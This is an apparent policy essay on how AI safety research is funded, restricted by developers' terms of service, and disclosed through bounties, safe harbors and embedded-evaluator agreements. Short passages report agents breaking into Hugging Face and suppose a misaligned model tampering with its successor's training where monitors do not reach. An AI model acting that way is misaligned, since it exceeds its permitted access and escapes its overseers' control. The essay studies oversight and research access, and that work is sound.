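| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
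| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The gap between companies and universities comes entirely from the first three rows. In the other five areas combined, the companies' share is slightly higher (2.9% against 2.2%). Universities have medical and business schools, so it isn't surprising that they write more about medicine and finance. Many of those papers may not concern risks, since only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers also counted as safety research. The gap in misinformation is harder to explain, because the universities' share is nearly three times the companies'. But the whole field, not just companies, seems to neglect most of these subjects.

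Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards from the comparison, although developers disclose much of their safety testing in these reports, which they issue with new models. They did not cover government institutes or nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. Choices like these can largely determine the result. For example, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) built its collection of safety papers partly from a list of 35 labs and selected authors, so it could easily miss safety researchers who work elsewhere.

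### Does a skewed mix show undue influence?

A company that profits from its models may prefer research that makes those models more useful. This is a reasonable worry, since sponsors have steered research agendas in medicine. But companies could also favor some topics because they work on what they know best, have models that others lack, or leave some subjects to universities.

An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models. Delaney and colleagues point out that such training began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to study it. Companies also have the models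 and engineers to test new training methods, so their expertise and access would lead them to study it too.

The next largest group, 24%, was about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from the numbers inside a model how it reaches its answers. Neither explanation fits this group very well. Delaney and colleagues think academics may be particularly well suited to this work because it doesn't require the largest models. Its commercial payoff is also less obvious than that of better feedback. Some of the mix of topics may reflect what the people in charge find interesting.

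Access to data is a poor explanation for the lack of research on models in use. Developers have the records of how people use their chatbots and what goes wrong, and outsiders mostly do not, so companies should dominate this area if access determines what they study. Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid publishing on it because the records could expose them to lawsuits or help competitors. Privacy may be another reason. Companies do use feedback from users to revise their models, so they may do more research than they publish.

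Leaving a subject to universities works well enough for ethics and bias, because academics can test a public model for bias without the developer's records, but not for harms that only show up in those records. Polanyi's helpers could divide up the puzzle because they saw one another's progress, but companies and universities do not seem to be working more closely together. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers AI papers from 2021 to 2025 and finds that joint work between academics and industry grew only about as fast as the total number of papers.

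A skewed mix of research topics is weak evidence of undue influence. The shortage of research on deployed models is better evidence that developers affect what others can study, though perhaps just by keeping their records private. None of these studies compares the same researchers' work before and after they took company money, which would be a more direct test.

Priorities have also changed since 2024. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers specifically on safety when AI systems interact, or on controlling an AI that may be working against its developer. They expected the first topic to stay neglected without outside funding. In 2026 Google DeepMind joined several other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on it. The call closed in August, a month after OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. Redwood Research did much of the early work on control,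 according to its funder Coefficient Giving. At least in this case, outsiders were working on an important question before the companies published research on it.

### Money from developers

Developers also pay for outside research. Anthropic's fellowship offers a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic describes as "aligned with our research priorities", and mostly use public models and other external tools. The aim is to publish, and over 80% of fellows in earlier groups produced papers. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic.

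The fellows are outside researchers only in a limited sense, because Anthropic sets the range of topics, supplies the mentors and may later hire them. A fellow who wanted to investigate Anthropic's own practices would need a project that fits the company's priorities and probably could not get the necessary records. The fellowship is still generous to people entering the field, and Anthropic has good reason to fund work that it finds useful.

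In April OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot fellowship to support what it calls independent research, running from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priorities include ethics, privacy, misuse and the oversight of agents. Fellows get a stipend, mentors and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to internal systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. OpenAI expects them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset.

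Pooling money from several companies reduces any one company's influence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with philanthropic partners and over $10 million. The independent Meridian Institute originally ran the fund. When Meridian announced in 2025 that it was closing, the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals, including an Apollo Research project on detecting scheming by AI agents. Applicants had to respond to calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluating agents and synthetic content. These subjects are important, but a study of whether a developer ignored its own staff's warnings wouldn't qualify under a call on biosecurity.

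The fund now appears to be winding down, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders updated on 1 November. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may replace it as a much larger source of money. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba runs the programme. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of these grants or any way to apply for safety funding, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it pays for research that might embarrass OpenAI.

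Nvidia, whose chips developers use to train their models, has promised computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It values the contribution at $250 million over five years.

### Philanthropy as a rival influence

Large donors are the main alternative to developers' money. Manifund collected the figures below. Many are estimates, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another.

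| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
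| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 70% of the money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. The table excludes what developers spend on their own safety teams, so it can't show whether companies or donors spend more.

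Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* uses a narrower definition and puts the funder's spending on technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The largest grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is about as much as all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025.

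The money also comes from fewer sources than the table suggests. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He promised Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A researcher turned down by one of these funders may find that the next relies on much the same money.

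Donors don't sell models, so they have no product launch to protect. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies but says that by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity, to keep its policy funding independent of the companies' fortunes. But its programme for founding new safety organisations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who wanted to start a group on medical errors or copyright would have to find funding elsewhere, and company papers also contain little on those subjects.

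Jaan Tallinn, the founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. In October the fund withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Donors are entitled to choose whom they support, but researchers who know of such decisions may watch what they say, much as they might if a company funded them.

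A developer that disapproves of a project can close the researcher's account or withhold a model's training records. A donor can do neither, though it can stop a project that has no other money by refusing a grant. Philanthropy therefore makes researchers less dependent on developers for money, but not for access.

Some organisations have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured the money in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the industry-backed AI Safety Fund. Losing any one of them would presumably hurt less than losing a sole funder. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, seems more exposed to the loss of a single funder. Its *Support us* page lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, and Coefficient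 Giving describes a $68 million renewal over three years.

Public money could offer another alternative, but governments sometimes fund research jointly with AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose named backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund found no breakdown of who gave how much. In the United States, the government agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on subjects such as interpretability and control. Its latest call offered one-year awards of about $1.5 million, which is substantial for a university team but small compared with the largest philanthropic grants.

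### A small world

Critics of AI safety research often object more to the field's insularity than to any single funder. Researchers who worry about extreme risks from AI tend to share workplaces, funders and friends. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives METR as an example. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and Longview. Transformer has a similar tie, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

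The AI safety research community is small because few people took the field seriously for years. A small community can move quickly, but its members may share assumptions that no one around them questions. Many researchers post their work online without waiting for peer review, and some publish mainly on LessWrong, a forum popular within the community. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, defends the speed by saying that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review is indeed not much use if the model has been replaced by the time reviewers reply. But papers that only like-minded people read do not get the kind of criticism Longino had in mind.

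Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics in language research complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods. Hendrycks may be wrong about the field's value, but if he is right about why it is popular, developers and donors can reinforce each other's preferences instead of balancing them.

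*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship among 4,564 researchers who had each contributed to more than one paper. Over 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. People usually work with others who share their interests, so this separation doesn't prove that anyone is being shut out. But it means that criticism from the other community has to come mostly from people who are not co-authors.

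Authors don't always disclose ties that would help readers judge their work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote an article on AI policy had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies. A count based only on the affiliations printed on papers would miss these.

### Setting priorities together

The Singapore Consensus is an attempt to involve more people in choosing research priorities. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting of researchers, officials, companies and civil society groups. The resulting report, published in July, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It updates a 2025 edition to reflect the past year's developments, particularly the spread of AI agents and growing misuse. The 14-person steering committee, made up mostly of academics, included someone from the Frontier Model Forum but nobody from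 a leading American developer.

The list of contributors has about 120 people on it, including the organisers. Ten of them (about 8%) work for large technology companies that build AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Adding the five from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also trains models, raises the share to about 12%. The Future of Life Institute has seven people on the list, including Tallinn, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have four between them. A headcount can't show whose suggestions went into the text, but it gives little reason to think that developers dominated.

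The resulting agenda includes loss of control and biological weapons, which already interest the big funders, as well as child safety and the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users' mental health. It also calls for secure access for independent testers. Some of these subjects barely appear in the companies' published papers, so bringing more people into the discussion may have broadened the agenda.

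But the Consensus has no research budget, so its organisers can only hope that funders will follow it. Nearly all its contributors are experts of some kind, so it is still some way from Kitcher's ideal of an agenda that ordinary citizens would endorse after learning the facts. Because over 100 people had to be able to accept the document, it may also leave out questions that one of them would find awkward.

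### Studies that nobody published or began

Counts of papers leave out research that companies keep to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a report that the company may be deliberately publishing less to protect its competitive position, and add that it has become less of a pure research lab since it took on the Gemini models. However, part of the fall may have nothing to do with secrecy, since Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published fewer papers and have no chatbots to protect from competitors.

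A company's review of papers could discourage researchers from starting a study, even if the company never forbids it. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. "Why would I pour all this time into it?" he remembered researchers thinking. His is only one account, and companies have good reasons to check papers for secrets.

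A researcher at a developer who wants to study whether its chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it may choose another subject if she expects the lawyers to block publication. There would then be no paper to count and no censored draft to leak. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on forming relationships with AI in their behavioural category. Researchers may have avoided the subject for this reason, but they may also have lacked interest in it or used different words in their abstracts.

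Rejected grant proposals would give a partial record of such studies. The AI Safety Fund turned down about 90 in its last round, and a 2026 round by grantmaking.ai, a smaller programme, funded 33 of 581 applications. If funders published the subjects of rejected proposals, with the applicants' consent, readers could check whether funders turn down some questions more often than others. This record would still leave out researchers who never applied.

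## What usage rules allow uninvited researchers to do

A researcher with her own money doesn't need a funder's approval, but she still needs access to a model. She usually has to open an account with the developer and accept the same terms of service as any other customer. These terms are a contract and normally incorporate a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model, so a developer can restrict researchers it has never heard of.

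Downloadable models are a partial exception, since a developer can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer. Longpre and colleagues gave this as one reason researchers did so much of their testing on Meta's Llama models. But the weights come with a licence, and the one for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

### One study from sign-up to publication

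Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous dieting advice to teenagers with eating disorders. She has no agreement with OpenAI, so the ordinary rules apply. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect in January, set those rules for individual customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

An uninvited researcher studying ChatGPT has to register with accurate information and may not share her account. She therefore can't sign up as a 14-year-old, and each of her assistants needs a separate account. If ChatGPT treats accounts registered to teenagers differently, she will have trouble finding out how.

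Because dangerous advice may be rare, she needs thousands of answers. OpenAI bans customers from extracting output "automatically or programmatically", so she can't use a script to collect them. Copying 5,000 conversations by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 167 hours. She could pay to use the API, which is built for programs to send prompts and comes under separate business terms, but teenagers use the app, which may behave differently.

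The psychologist can ask ordinary questions without breaking any rule. But she would also like to know how well the refusals hold up, since a determined teenager might not give up after one. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" and make no exception for research, although OpenAI may authorise some under its other policies. If she tries to work out whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, she may also break the ban on reverse engineering, which covers the service's "underlying components".

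A researcher might want to use answers from an OpenAI model to train a detector for harmful dieting advice. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using output to develop models that compete with the company. Its business terms make an exception, with conditions, for models that mainly classify or organise data, so a customer using the API could probably build the detector. A small chatbot that reproduced the harmful advice for study would be riskier, because OpenAI might call it a competitor.

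OpenAI can suspend a researcher's account if it determines that she broke the terms or that her use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". She can appeal to its support team, but the terms set no deadline for an answer and provide no outside reviewer. If she takes the dispute to arbitration, the terms limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what she paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is greater. The interruption to her work matters more than the money, especially if she uses the same account for other research.

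OpenAI's terms probably restrict an uninvited researcher least when she publishes. They don't forbid criticism, and as between her and OpenAI, she owns the output. She also has to follow OpenAI's sharing and publication policy, in which the company said in 2024 that it was important for the wider world to be able to evaluate its products. She would be much less free to publish if she had joined a programme that requires a nondisclosure agreement.

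### The risk of a lawsuit

A developer that objects to a study might also threaten to sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. A developer could argue that running a test its terms forbid is unauthorised access, or that a safeguard is one of these locks. It is uncertain whether courts would accept either argument.

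Longpre and colleagues say that these risks "are not theoretical", but their examples of threatened researchers come from computer security and social media. Their closest example in generative AI is a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, which OpenAI tried to have dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's research on its models amounted to hacking. A psychologist studying dieting advice isn't gathering evidence for a lawsuit, as the newspaper was, but a university lawyer who read about the case might still advise her to choose another subject.

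In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) supported an exemption from Section 1201 for research on AI safety and trustworthiness. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also endorsed one. But Klyman and colleagues warned that an exemption alone would not reassure researchers, because they could still face claims under the anti-hacking law.

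No company can promise immunity from prosecution. A researcher who deliberately generates certain images may commit a crime whatever her purpose, and some violations of the hacking and copyright laws are also crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines such research in terms of security flaws, so the policy might not cover a study of bad advice from AI models.

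### The 2024 safe harbor study

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues released the safe harbor paper, the founding study of these rules. They compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven had usage policies, but none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection.

Anthropic and Meta promised legal protection only for research on traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and reserved the right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. OpenAI made a similar promise and extended it to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though it remained unclear exactly what those terms covered. Cohere allowed stress testing if researchers reported any harmful outputs immediately, but it made no explicit promise of legal protection.

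Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process for suspended accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Google and Inflection gave users some explanation for blocked prompts, but no company gave a specific reason.

The group also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the case they do describe, Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Replacing the accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also banned credit cards and email addresses.

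These reports show that suspensions happened, but the study doesn't count them or the researchers who broke the rules without consequences. It describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Its account of how researchers respond comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. As they point out, this leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so the deterrent effect could be larger than they describe.

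Fear of suspension may also change which questions people study. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose milder tests over more offensive or dangerous ones, or study text instead of more troubling images. In a talk of the same title, Longpre added that researchers may fear losing the chance of a job at the company they test.

### Legal and technical protection

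Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily make two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The company would treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that would restrict the work. It could not decide alone who was acting in good faith.

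Even then, a company could still close the psychologist's account, so the group also proposed a technical safe harbor. Companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. They would not limit research on the grounds that it might be against their interests. They would also offer a transparent appeals process and reinstate researchers they had suspended by mistake.

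In return, researchers would test only systems within the agreed scope and avoid harming users or disrupting services. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies. They would report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Many companies already set similar duties for computer security researchers.

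More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a statement in which some of the paper's authors wrote that only a fairly small group of company-selected researchers had legal permission to test models already in use.

### What developers permit in late 2026

Progress after the letter was slow. Seven months before the study, leading AI companies had pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Yet Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which shares several authors with the study, found no major developer with comprehensive protections. Klyman and colleagues' explanation is that many company legal teams are risk averse, and that multiple companies have indicated they won't change their policies until the government makes them.

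Developers have since opened more ways to report flaws, but these often exclude jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bug bounty, which pays people who report AI agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information or weaknesses in how it controls accounts. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private programmes for some kinds of harm. For the one on biological risks, OpenAI accepts applications on a rolling basis, selects the participants and requires them to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

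*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) contains the fullest comparison of current practice. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS and has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Both would benefit from better reporting channels, but they also have direct experience with the current ones. The table draws on their account and OpenAI's own pages.

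| Developer | Where an outsider can report a jailbreak | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for biological risks | Acceptance by OpenAI and a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Acceptance by Anthropic and a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity programme for its Claude Fable 5 model | Open to anyone, unpaid, no nondisclosure agreement |
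| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme |

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme comes closest to what the 2024 group wanted. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same flaw to other developers. Anthropic set up the programme after the American government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over the model's cyber capabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the programme's openness to that pressure. Their explanation is plausible, because Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks has much stricter rules. Its participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose any flaw, even one the company has already fixed.

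A reporting channel is also of little use if nobody answers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's account, and the company may have acted without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

None of these channels necessarily protects a researcher's account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbors may not clearly apply to people who look for harmful outputs, since developers often exclude jailbreaks from their security programs. In January HackerOne (2026), which runs vulnerability reporting for other companies, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that it is voluntary and covers people who study safety. But a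 researcher can rely on it only if the company whose model she tests has adopted it. Anthropic, for instance, takes security reports through HackerOne, but that doesn't by itself mean it has adopted the safe harbor.

### Reporting a flaw

If the psychologist does find dangerous advice, OpenAI may not be the only company that needs to know, because the same flaw often affects similar models from several developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 people, proposes a common system for reporting such flaws. As Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they would also say how often the outputs appear in response to relevant prompts.

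The frequency matters because a developer can't tell from a single shocking transcript how common the problem is. If the psychologist gets dangerous advice in 15 of 5,000 conversations, she can report a rate of 0.3% for the prompts she used. Company staff can then repeat the test to see whether a fix has lowered the rate.

A new coordination centre would pass each report to the affected developers, app makers and government agencies. It would also help to settle requests for more time and decide how long to keep sensitive details from the public, so that decision would no longer rest with the company that has most reason to delay. The group wanted developers to widen their bounties beyond security and to promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken their rules of engagement. Its members came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft,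 but this doesn't mean that either company adopted the proposal.

In July 2026 some of the same people released a working demonstration called FLARE-AI. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more. FLARE-AI requires answers to only six questions, with up to 30 for people who want to give more detail, and produces one report that can go to many recipients. Anthropic and Google advised on its development. But so far only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly from it, so it reduces paperwork without guaranteeing that anyone will read the reports.

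The California report of June 2025 supports much of this programme. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models. They say thousands of outsiders are willing to help and are more diverse and independent than company teams. They describe the "suppressive effects" of terms that prohibit safety research and call for a safe harbor and better ways to pass on findings. Their evidence on suppression comes mainly from earlier work by the safe harbor group, which included Bommasani. The report therefore gave the argument more official attention but added little evidence on how many studies the rules had prevented.

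### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Developers have good reason to be cautious because they often can't tell a researcher from an attacker by the prompts alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. If developers exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, terrorists could make the same claim.

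Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. Publishing a jailbreak that works for many kinds of harmful request could immediately help attackers, perhaps against several companies' models. Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, it would benefit from knowing about the jailbreaks it can't fix quickly.

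Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. A ban on honest testing doesn't stop dishonest testers, but adversaries may not find every flaw, and a successful test can leave dangerous instructions on a researcher's laptop. Longpre and colleagues are more careful. They would make researchers show afterwards that they had followed the rules, and they acknowledge that the trade-offs need more study. Judging people afterwards works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a company can wait for the facts before it sues but may have only minutes to decide whether to block someone who seems to be making a weapon.

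Identity checks would help a little by discouraging people who don't want the police to know their names and by allowing a company to contact a researcher before closing her account. But they don't show what someone intends, and they may exclude capable people who have no university or employer to vouch for them. The developer would also know who is investigating it. If its model then behaved differently for known researchers, their results would no longer show what ordinary customers experience.

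Advance registration gives better evidence of intent. Longpre and colleagues sketch a system in which researchers fill in a form with their affiliation, topic, timetable and any forbidden subjects they expect to touch on. When a company flags an account, it checks for a matching form. Suppose it flags 1,000 accounts, of which 20 belong to researchers, and 15 of those researchers have registered. Staff could look closely at those 15, plus any impostors who had filled in the form, without investigating all 1,000. The other five researchers would still need a way to appeal.

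Registration would hinder open inquiry, however. Under this plan, a company would consider whether the violations fit the registered topic, so a researcher who followed an unexpected lead could lose her protection. She would also reveal to the company what she planned to study before she had any results. An independent body could reduce both problems by keeping the forms sealed until a company flagged an account, and by letting researchers add topics as they worked.

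Disclosure rules deal with dangerous findings more directly. A researcher can tell the developer first, give it time to make a fix, and leave the harmful details out of what she publishes. Without a time limit, a company could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never fixing the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, and let them tell governments and other affected developers sooner.

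The safeguards needed depend on the subject. For research on dieting advice, disclosure rules and a fair appeals process would probably be enough. A developer could reasonably require someone testing whether a model helps with pathogens to prove her identity, register and keep her results on a secure computer. Neither case requires giving the developer the power to reject a question because the answer might embarrass it.

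### Approved researchers and approved questions

Researcher access programmes offer a safer route for people the developer selects. Depending on the company, participants may get free credits, early access or permission to run tests that the usual terms forbid. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues praised such programmes but found that companies often didn't notify rejected applicants. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Klyman and colleagues say that much of the published research on these topics comes from groups with direct connections to the companies they assess.

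A company that selects researchers also selects research questions, even if it never forbids any. Applicants usually state what they want to study, so if the company accepts a biologist and rejects a psychologist, it will hear more about pathogens than about eating disorders. It may just have too few staff to support both, but applicants who see which projects it accepts will probably propose similar ones next time.

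The scope of a bounty has a similar effect. To qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, an attack that hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time. This saves staff from chasing flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten could still hurt many people. Outside its listed categories, OpenAI may reward flaws that have a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A chatbot that gradually makes lonely people dependent on it may have no simple fix. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's separate security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, which suggests that researchers respond to bounties. If rewards go mainly to flaws that are easy to reproduce and repair, researchers have less reason to look for other kinds.

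The choice of researchers matters even more when a developer offers a model only to approved partners. The developer may have a good reason, such as the model's unusual ability to break into computers. But a safe harbor that protects researchers from losing their accounts can't help a psychologist without access. If the partners are mostly companies defending their own networks, they will naturally test whether the model finds holes in their software. They have little reason to check how it talks to a distressed teenager, and other outside researchers can't check without access.

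Published selection criteria would at least let outsiders see whom a developer was excluding. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which had also published the memo by Klyman and colleagues, published another calling for such criteria for "trusted partners". Longpre and colleagues went further, proposing that universities or nonprofits approve researchers and answer for any misuse by those they approve. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A developer could still choose a few friendly institutions and exclude its critics, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that the National AI Research Resource, an American government programme that provides researchers with computing and data, help choose the institutions.

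## The agreements under which invited evaluators work

A developer's invited evaluators can see far more than its customers can, but they must first sign an agreement. The agreement requires them to keep secrets, and it may also let the developer limit what they study, whom they talk to and what they publish. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised that these limits would be light. Only one of the six arrangements the two companies announced by mid-November comes close to meeting that promise.

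### What the companies promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called on the AI industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. Reuters reported in October that he said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day as the essay by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, adds that he offered them desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. A few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

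An evaluator's level of access does not determine whether she may publish. She could be allowed to read all of a developer's files but barred from publishing anything, or be free to publish about a model that she had only queried through an API.

Evaluators wanted more access because outsiders had mostly tested the final checkpoint of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a company may use a model internally long before selling it, so a misaligned model could do damage before these tests take place, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The tests also miss weaknesses in the company's own procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every place where the model runs. Apollo thinks that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because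 the problem arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was vaguer than Altman's promise. The company said it would let outside groups assess models during training, and might bring them into its offices for the most sensitive work. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, but it named no partner and set no terms. OpenAI also said that month that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. This is sensible planning, but an employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague or open another file without renegotiating a contract, and assessors would lose that advantage. Large companies also restrict what their own staff can see, however, so "employee-like" could accurately describe access to one team's files.

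Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the companies' promises but warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

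### The talks over publication

Two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams work and stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once.

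Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

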